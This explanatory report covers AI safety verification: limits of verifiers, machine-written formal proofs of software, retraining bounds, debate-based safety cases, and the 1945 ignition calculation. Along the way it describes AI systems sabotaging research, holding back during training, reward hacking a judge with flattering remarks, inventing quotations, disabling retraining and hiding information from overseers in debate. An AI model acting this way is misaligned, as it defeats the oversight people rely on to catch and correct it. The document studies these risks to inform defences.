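With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation for that long. But a gatekeeper that is much faster than this on every program must leave some undecided or make mistakes.

Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and no program it must refuse, not a verdict on every program. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were not typical. An untrusted AI might write such programs on purpose, but a sound gatekeeper would refuse them, so the result would be lost work rather than harm.

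Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues more broadly that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for every system over an unlimited range of inputs, although it can have any two of these properties. The argument rests partly on Katz and colleagues' result that verifying a neural network is NP-complete. Agarwal notes that NP-completeness is the relevant limit for today's language models, because Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision.

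The other part is weaker because it treats the verifier as if it could only test inputs. Suppose a system outputs 1 for every number between 0 and 1 that is above a threshold, and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs except between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no input there can't distinguish them. Agarwal concludes that a sound and fast verifier must reject some aligned systems. But a verifier could read the threshold from the code. Agarwal's own experiment used a verifier that reads a network's parameters. It proved a property for infinitely many inputs at once, covering 49% of the region of interest, but failed to prove it for the whole region. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't establish a limit on proofs.

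The dairy's checker is already incomplete, because it refuses some safe proposals. Agarwal accepts that guarantees over a limited range of inputs are still possible, but says the difficulty is then making sure the range covers real use.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses a different kind of mathematics, based on the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. This length, called the text's Kolmogorov complexity, is high for a million random digits and low for a million zeros. Hasan represents an AI's input, its output and the policy it must follow as one text, x. The theorem states that every sound proof system has a limit such that, for any number n above it, the system cannot prove the combined statement "x complies with the policy, and its complexity is greater than n".

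To see why, suppose there were such proofs for very large n. A short program could go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one of this kind and print the text x it mentions. The program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes about log n digits. For large n, the program would therefore be much shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that x has no program that short.

Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. That doesn't follow, because the obstacle to proving the combined statement is its second half, the claim that the case is complex. Suppose the policy is that the first digit of a record must be 1. Half of all binary records comply, most of them with very high complexity, and a verifier can certify any of them by reading that digit. It can't prove that they are complex, but safety doesn't require that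 proof. Hasan's practical advice to attach a proof to each decision fits the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues well.

The theorems therefore allow a checker that never approves an unsafe proposal but sometimes rejects safe ones. Whether it would reject too many to be useful in practice depends on the particular design.

### How practical is it for frontier systems?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. It listed three lines of work: turning what a learned system knows into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from smaller verified parts.

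More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. They judge that methods for measuring safety in provable numbers are neither common nor practical for the most capable AI models. Current techniques can't provide strong assurances about how these models behave, although further work may make some of them practical. They also mention more limited uses for formal proofs, such as checking the code that AI systems write and the software that contains them.

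## Machine-written proofs of ordinary software

A proof about software requires only a description of the program and the computer that runs it, not a model of voters or human cells. The British programme that funds work on Guaranteed Safe AI has turned towards such proofs since late 2025, partly because AI systems have become good at writing them.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed the programme, which aimed to show that the most capable AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, like the checker between the dairy's controller and its heater.

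ARIA had set aside £18 million for a machine-learning team to train specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the competition for this funding. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won.

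The money went to the tools, which let AI agents write models, specifications and proofs and have them checked. Dalrymple also wanted results sooner, and work on software gives quicker feedback than work on physical systems. The leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

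By May 2026 Nora Ammann had become programme director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026). It adds a second reason for the change: a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims for "societal resilience" instead, starting with cybersecurity. Controllers with monitors and backups remain a later goal.

Neither reason is a technical failure of gatekeepers. The second is a concession to the objection that a checker can't protect anyone from an AI that runs without one. Verified software in a waterworks would help even against an AI whose makers never agreed to use a checker.

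This had a precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of the components was seL4, the core of an operating system. But verification on this scale was extremely laborious. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of program.

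### From fuzz tests to proofs

Language models reduced this effort in stages. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed an expert as "project manager". In February 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* described a 6,000-line proof that a model wrote under human guidance.

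The largest step came in October 2026, when Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs use, for example to read a file format. All 123 belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes, a method called fuzzing.

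Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the test's expected result into a statement about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 entry points exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a programmer's check in the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

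The fuzz tests also supplied the specification, which is hard to get in most attempts at proof. A crash is a failure whatever the library is for, so nobody had to define a word like "confidential" first.

A small example shows how a proof can cover so many inputs. Suppose a program copies an input of n bytes, one at a time, into a space with room for 100, and i is the number of bytes copied so far. A write is safe if i is at most 99 when it happens. The first write is safe because i is 0, but the proof also has to show that the program stops before writing with i = 100. If the program stops only when i reaches n, no such proof exists, because n could be 5,000. The failed attempt reveals a bug, since a long input would overwrite whatever lies beyond the space, and attackers can sometimes use this to take over a computer. If a programmer makes the loop stop at 100 as well, the proof takes two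 short steps that cover every possible n: the first write is safe, and after any safe write the next one is safe too.

Claude found real bugs while constructing the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, along with fixes. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, the kind of error in the example. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much fuller specification than "never crashes".

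The proofs come to about 180 million lines, the figure also given in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The work took a few weeks, but at the pace of the seL4 proofs it would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison is rough, because a line in one proof may prove much less than a line in another.

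### What the 239 proofs cover

Claude's proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that a processor executes. People write source code, which a program called a compiler translates into these instructions, sometimes wrongly. Unlike a proof about source code, a proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler having translated correctly.

However, the instructions were for RISC-V, a type of processor that is easier to describe mathematically than the x86 processors in most desktop computers. The same library compiled for x86 is a different list of instructions, so the proof doesn't carry over. Other teams are working on proofs for x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what is probably the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running under Linux.

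Anthropic's model of the computer also assumes a fixed amount of memory, a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time) and a program contained in one file. The proofs therefore don't rule out faults that occur when threads interfere with each other, a program loads other code as it runs, or the hardware malfunctions. They apply only to the 239 entry points, so a program that calls the same library in another way might still crash it.

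Where Claude had to repair a library before it could complete the proof, the proof applies to the repaired version and does not protect people who still run the old one. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so 239 is a count of successes, not a success rate.

Freedom from crashes is also a weak guarantee. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work, which rarely cause a crash. For example, a hospital's mail program could send every record to the wrong clinic without crashing.

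### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Nobody will read, or needs to read, the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for Rocq, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). Rocq is built around a much smaller program called the kernel, which uses a fixed set of logical rules. For example, one rule lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

The kernel checks a proof step by step, accepting a statement only if it is an axiom or if one of the rules produces it from statements already accepted. If step four million asserts that i is at most 99, and no rule yields this from the earlier steps, the kernel rejects the proof, whether its author was careless, dishonest or a language model that made something up. As Kleppmann (2025) writes of language models in *Prediction*, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will force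 the AI to try again.

This protection is unusual because it doesn't weaken as the author becomes more capable. A more capable AI might persuade a human reviewer to accept a bad argument, but it can't make an invalid step follow from the rules. It could still exploit a bug in the kernel, which is one reason to keep the kernel small.

Mathematics provides an even clearer case. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers needed two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. In 2026 Claude spent 11 days writing a 13-million-line version of the repaired proof in Lean, another proof assistant. Anthropic reports that Lean checked every step and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out cheating by adding the conclusion as an axiom.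 A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Lean's main mathematical library, which guards against Claude proving an easier theorem under the same name.

For software, too, people can concentrate on what the kernel can't check. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the type of processor found in most phones. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the kernel can check. The proofs rest on 26,000 lines containing the specifications and the description of the processor, which people have to trust and so need to read carefully.

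### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Those 520 pages matter because a correct proof of the wrong specification is worthless. Suppose we ask an AI to write a routine that sorts numbers, and we specify only that no number in the returned list may be larger than the one after it. Given 3, 1, 3, the routine should return 1, 3, 3. But a routine that always returns an empty list also meets the specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof that it does is very short, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

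We can add requirements until the loopholes close. Each row of this table keeps the requirements above it.

| Requirement | A result it allows for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|
| The list is in order | An empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same numbers as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It contains each number as often as the input does | Only 1, 3, 3 |

The last requirement leaves only one possible answer for any list of numbers, but it doesn't limit how long the routine may take. If the theorem covers only what the routine returns when it finishes, the theorem also holds for a routine that never finishes. The requirement also doesn't prevent the routine from sending a copy of the list to a stranger.

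Much larger projects leave similar gaps, usually on purpose. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified the compiled code of xv6, a small operating system. They proved that its core, the kernel, doesn't crash. They haven't yet proved either that every running program eventually makes progress or that one program can't read another's data.

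Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder for an AI to "reward hack" than ordinary tests. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the intended job, for example by memorising the answers to the tests. A proof prevents memorising because it has to cover every input. But it doesn't stop an AI from always returning the empty list, which would earn full marks on every input.

Most people would spot the problem in a sorting routine, but a missing requirement is much harder to find in thousands of lines about a messaging protocol. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. An AI can help with this too, but the kernel can't check whether the specification it writes matches what users wanted. In *Formal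 Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), a project on processor design, AI agents wrote most of the proof, but the researchers had to approve any change to the specification. They also compared about 500 lines of definitions with the originals by hand.

### How verified programs still fail

The compression program lean-zip shows where bugs can remain in a program despite a proof. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem would also hold for a program that copied the data without shrinking it. It doesn't cover compressed files from other sources, which an attacker can design freely.

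A Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip over a weekend, according to a post on kirancodes.me. In 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the program itself, but it did find two bugs, which jmason.ie (2026) traces to different gaps. One allowed an attacker to make the program unusable, and nobody had written a specification against that. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed to be correct.

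The model of the processor can also be wrong. The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and another in the RISC-V model that its proofs depend on.

Sometimes the proof is about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated 4,071 functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. They compared each translation with the real function on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the translations. This work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the program or corrupt memory. The theorems hold for every input to the translated functions, but the evidence that these match the real ones is statistical at best. By the rule of three, 30,000 matching results put the rate of disagreement below one in 10,000 for inputs like those tested.

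Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues from cases like these that a proof of correctness is harder to check than a bug report. A bug report needs only one bad input, which anyone can confirm by running the program. A proof covers all inputs, so a mistake in a definition, in the model of the machine or in the checker may invalidate it entirely. Even seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert had bugs, although experts wrote them, others reviewed them at length and people built further systems on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than anyone can review so closely. He wants people to stop using that phrase and to state which properties of which program they have proved, and what they trusted.

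That seems right, and it doesn't make the proofs less useful. Both bugs in lean-zip were outside the part the theorem covered, so testers could use the theorem to decide where not to spend their time. Keles is himself very optimistic about verification, at least for components with precise rules, such as databases. He thinks it has much less to offer for a user interface, just as there is a formula for a car's engine but not for a comfortable seat.

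### The code around a model and the code it writes

Learned systems run on ordinary software, so these methods could protect them too. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research into whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs".

Several layers of such infrastructure now have proofs: a processor design, a small operating system, many common libraries and the code that encrypts messages. No complete system has one yet. A company that had all of these proofs for its own computers would be much harder to break into, and so less likely to have a model's parameters stolen. Software with such proofs could also confine an AI agent to the files and connections its operators allow. However, large models run on many specialised chips with their own software, which none of these proofs covers.

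Proofs can also protect people from the code that a model writes. An operator could refuse to run any program without a proof that it has the required properties. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the model has to find the proof and the operator only has to check it. The operator will still refuse some safe programs, as the dairy's checker does. This protection works even if the model is untrustworthy, provided that somebody else has checked the specification.

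These proofs don't constrain what a model decides within the limits it has been given. Suppose the hospital proves that every outgoing document passes through its filter, that no malformed file can crash the filter, and that the computer carries out the network's arithmetic exactly as specified. If the network scores a confidential discharge note in Turkish just below the threshold for blocking, the verified software will still send the note to the insurer, as its specification requires.

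## A safety argument that works only where single errors are cheap

The hospital could make each mistake less harmful instead of looking for a better guarantee. Suppose it holds every outgoing document for a day, so staff can recall any that the filter wrongly released, and retrains the filter each week on the mistakes reviewers find. The filter will still release the Turkish discharge note the first time. But if staff recall the note before anyone reads it and the filter learns from the mistake, the hospital may not need a proof about Turkish notes.

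In 2021 Paul Christiano gave this idea a more exact form. A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters little, so that we care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A low-stakes setting also requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

### What retraining can promise

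Christiano compares the learned system with an aligned one, meaning one that does what people want from it. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from one of them, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with the aligned system, within the order of

ρk√T

This leaves out a constant factor, which the examples below ignore.

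| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | £1 million | £100 |
| £1,000 | 10 | 1 million | £10 million | £10 |
| £1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | £100,000 | £10 |
| £1 billion | 10 | 10,000 | £1 trillion | £100 million |

In the first row, a system that never learned could lose £10 million, so retraining removes at least nine-tenths of the possible loss. The bound in the last row is useless, because it would take 10^16 decisions to bring the average loss per decision down to £100, and few organisations would survive the first mistake.

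The square root comes from a standard result about systems that make a decision, find out what it cost, adjust and go on to the next. Suppose the system has one parameter, w, and let w* be the fixed value that would have lost least over all T decisions. After each decision, training moves w by η × g, where g is the slope of the loss and η sets the step size. The squared distance to w* becomes

(w − ηg − w*)² = (w − w*)² − 2ηg(w − w*) + η²g²

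If the loss is convex, which means roughly that its graph is a single bowl, then g(w − w*) is at least the extra loss from using w instead of w*. An expensive mistake therefore moves w closer to w*, apart from a small overshoot of η²g². The squared distance starts at some value D² and can't fall below zero, so there is a limit to how many expensive mistakes the system can make. If no slope is steeper than G, adding up all T steps gives

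total extra loss ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The best choice of η is D/(G√T), which makes the right-hand side DG√T. This is the case k = 1, and Christiano expects longer delays to work in much the same way.

This calculation doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones, so it holds even if an opponent picks them. Retraining can therefore handle fringe inputs in a low-stakes setting. The system may get them wrong at first, because its earlier data fit many possible rules, but the mistakes then become training data. Suppose the clinic abroad sends 1,000 documents a day, and one in 100 is in the format that the filter always releases. With weekly retraining, about 70 will get through before the filter first learns from any of them. These errors are only a nuisance if staff can recall the documents in time, but retraining can't undo a leak.

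The proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Training might settle in a poor local minimum where the system loses an extra £50 per decision indefinitely, so the total extra loss would grow in proportion to T. Christiano argues heuristically that failing to find the best parameters hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, and that any good alignment method must already come with an explanation of why an aligned system is not much harder to find. The experiments Christiano knew of broadly fitted this argument. Waymo's incidents with school buses continued after the software update, which is a reason for some caution.

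### Debate as a source of feedback

Even the proof for convex losses assumes that someone can work out the loss from each decision. Reviewers can do this for a hospital letter, but they may be unable to judge a long research project by an AI system that knows more than they do. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes that a second AI system provide the feedback. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

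Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One system gives an answer, a second system acts as critic and attacks it, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards whichever system won. A false answer needs a false step in its defence, and the critic can win by exposing that step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The system that wrote the change traces the function's steps, and the critic disputes one that uses library code. Soon the dispute depends on which version of the library is installed, and the judge can check that without understanding the program.

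The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which follows one line of play but still gives evidence about who is the better player.

Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent would work in an offline data centre that the company resets after each task, and further debates would check each finished paper. The argument has four main claims.

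| Claim | Planned support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can | Evidence that more training no longer helps and that the system isn't holding back | Nobody knows how to show that it isn't holding back |
| A system that debates this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A proof about the rules of debate, and trials of human judges | Arguments too complicated to refute, and judges' biases |
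| The share of errors stays small in use | Debate and retraining continue throughout | Retraining may come too late |
| Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | An estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take | Errors may be coordinated or build up over time |

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which a hostile system chooses every error. Suppose one task takes 1,000 actions, the error rate is one in 1,000, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If errors were independent, ten or more would occur in only about one task in nine million. But a hostile system could behave perfectly in nine tasks and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be one in 1,000, but it would sabotage a tenth of its tasks. A limit on the average error rate therefore gives much less protection against a system that chooses when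 to fail than against one whose errors are independent.

Imperfect feedback also changes Christiano's bound. If debate leaves a share ε′ of answers wrong, Buhl and colleagues put the total loss at the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

With ρ = £1,000, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, both terms come to £10 per decision after a million decisions. As T grows further, the first term keeps shrinking per decision, but the second stays at £10, because retraining can't correct errors the judge never recognises.

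### Holding back during training

Training can reward only what a system tries. If a debater never uses a strong counterargument, perhaps to avoid revealing something, training can't make that counterargument more common. Buhl and colleagues regard this as a major gap in their sketch. They list several early ideas for closing it, including one that uses the formal heuristic arguments ARC is working on. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable language models might resist training by limiting what they try.

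### Arguments that neither side can refute

Debate also fails if a false argument is so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. Beth Barnes discovered this at OpenAI in debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who didn't know the answers. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, described the result in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in June 2026. A dishonest debater could win with a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater could locate. The honest debater could only say that the argument probably had a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

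Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules to shift this burden. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a tangled argument no longer helps a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average without much more computation than the prover.

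In return, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. If it has only an unstable argument, it may lose, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version dates from July 2026.

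*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published studies on it are sound and support it. The first debater lists 66 studies as meeting both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 are wrongly listed. By checking one of the 66 at random, the second debater has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a wrongly listed study. If the first debater had listed only 50 studies, a single wrongly listed one could overturn the claim, and the chance of finding it would be one in 50. In that case the second debater can object that the argument is too sensitive, and the first debater loses.

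Each chosen study becomes the next claim to debate. With five levels and a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has a one-in-1,024 chance of exposing the lie. By the rule of three, about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. A complete check would require 99^5 judgments, or about 9.5 billion. The guarantee now covers every question rather than an average, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

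Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better without assuming something about how people judge. This limit matters because many good arguments are sensitive. If a conclusion needs every one of 100 steps, one false step overturns it. A prover can sometimes add redundant evidence, such as many overlapping tests of a program, but nobody knows how many research questions allow this. Irving said in the June interview, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October is an improvement, but it doesn't extend the class of problems that debate can handle.

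### Fooling the judge

The theorems also assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but a debater can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser, which might defend either answer, brought no improvement. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are useful, but the judges were still far from reliable, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

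AI judges would be much cheaper, and the sketch relies on simulated human judgment. In the same study, debate helped some AI judges and seemed to harm others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when to expect a benefit. On programming and logic problems, a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticisms rather than just summarising them. With the critic's help, these judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a judge.

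None of these experiments trained the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using mathematics problems with known answers. They trained one model to get high scores from a weaker AI judge and another to win debates before the same judge. The first model soon learned to cheat by adding remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy eventually fell. The debate-trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the first model, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

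The more important result is that accuracy held up, because on questions without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when to stop training. In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers, and training for debate overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test, since a system with its own hidden goal might behave differently.

The success also depended on a 150-word limit for each criticism. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge tended to find long criticisms convincing. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that current debate methods will usually teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. But a short limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Mathematics is probably a favourable case too, because a false step is easier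 to identify there than in a dispute about research strategy.

The evidence for the second claim is therefore better than in 2025, but the proofs depend on a reliable judge, and the evidence for that reliability is still heuristic.

### Can developers correct odd behaviour in time?

The third claim depends on an older disagreement. In an online exchange in 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans for building advanced AI, objected to Christiano's assumption that training a system for some behaviour will produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky expects a system that mostly behaves as intended but has "weird squiggles", hidden irregularities that unusual inputs can set off. These inputs may look ordinary, like the altered images that fool classifiers. A more capable system will search for unusual ways to reach its goals, and so will set off its irregularities more often. Yudkowsky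 doubts that any realistic amount of computing power can remove all the irregularities.

Christiano replied that developers don't have to predict these inputs. They can train the system on whatever strange situations it creates, and repeat this as the situations change. If they can tolerate a small share of errors, they can continue until the system behaves well on average.

Later experiments give each of them some support. KataGo's developers could easily train it to stop any particular attack, as Christiano would expect, but researchers kept finding new attacks, as Yudkowsky would. In the June interview, Irving gave another example, a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow that had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after further training on poetry. Developers could correct this once they had seen it, and a few offensive poems in a laboratory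 did little harm.

The two differ most over errors that leave no time for correction. Christiano treats these as a separate and harder problem. For example, a system might respond to a new situation by disabling the process meant to retrain it. The bound would then be worthless, because it holds only if retraining continues. Christiano hopes to train systems to stay well away from any irreversible action, which may be much easier to learn than exactly what people want in every case.

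Yudkowsky thinks even this is hard, because a capable system will tend to find reasons not to defer to people. He compares a system that remains deferential with a mind that keeps believing 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17), however much it learns and however often the belief causes trouble. Such a mind may be possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

Christiano thought there was more than a one in three chance that alignment methods will scale up with AI without much extra work, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance below one in ten. Neither figure would justify relying on retraining alone where one error could be disastrous. For ordinary errors in a low-stakes setting, Christiano has the better argument, because people can see the errors and fix them one at a time.

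### When small errors aren't cheap

Low stakes can be hard to recognise. Christiano acknowledges that a society could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. Each decision might appear to cost less than £1,000, and retraining would not correct for any hidden cost because no one had recorded it. Another participant in the exchange with Yudkowsky pointed out that dividing a large task into small decisions doesn't help much if the same fault affects many of them.

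Debate can miss gradual harm even when every verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies rules under which a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses only if one of them is too far from the truth. The debater can shift each report slightly without affecting the result, and use the shifts to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. At a thousandth of a bit per round, 1,000 rounds could convey up to one bit, enough to answer a hidden yes-or-no question. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias, which limits this method but not every way of selecting or framing true statements.

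Buhl and colleagues recognise the same danger in research papers whose statements are all true but subtly misleading. Resetting the data centre after each task makes it harder for the agent to build on earlier deceptions. But people keep the papers, and a misleading result could influence the design of the next AI system. The most harm that one decision can do then depends on how much people rely on it, which no one can determine from the decision alone.

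They don't think their argument is strong with current techniques, and they doubt the most dangerous superhuman systems will ever operate in a low-stakes setting. They see more promise in using somewhat weaker systems, under careful restrictions, to do the research that would make stronger ones safe. For settings where one action could be disastrous, they suggest debating many proposed actions before carrying any out. This would help against occasional mistakes, but if the judge has a consistent blind spot, a harmful proposal that exploits it could win every debate.

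## Colliders and the first atomic bomb: how far to trust a calculated risk

Debate and retraining can't help if a learning machine's first bad action kills everyone. Physicists had to consider a catastrophe on that scale before the first atomic explosion in 1945, and again before two large particle colliders started up. They couldn't do a trial run, so they had to rely on an argument that nothing terrible would happen.

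### Would the bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made nearby nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project.

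*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes the calculation that answered Teller's question. The bomb heats a ball of air, and some nitrogen nuclei fuse. The particles produced by fusion share their energy with nearby nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. The electrons give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Fusion can spread only if it supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

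Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller included a worst case in which any two nuclei that touched would fuse. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, which they called a "disquieting feature" (quoted by Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*). At about 116 billion degrees, the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. Bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees, however, and fusion is far rarer at those temperatures.

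Their report dates from 1946, the year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, had done a simpler calculation in 1942 and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Konopinski's work had also settled the question before the test. At the test, Bethe worried only that the bomb might not go off properly.

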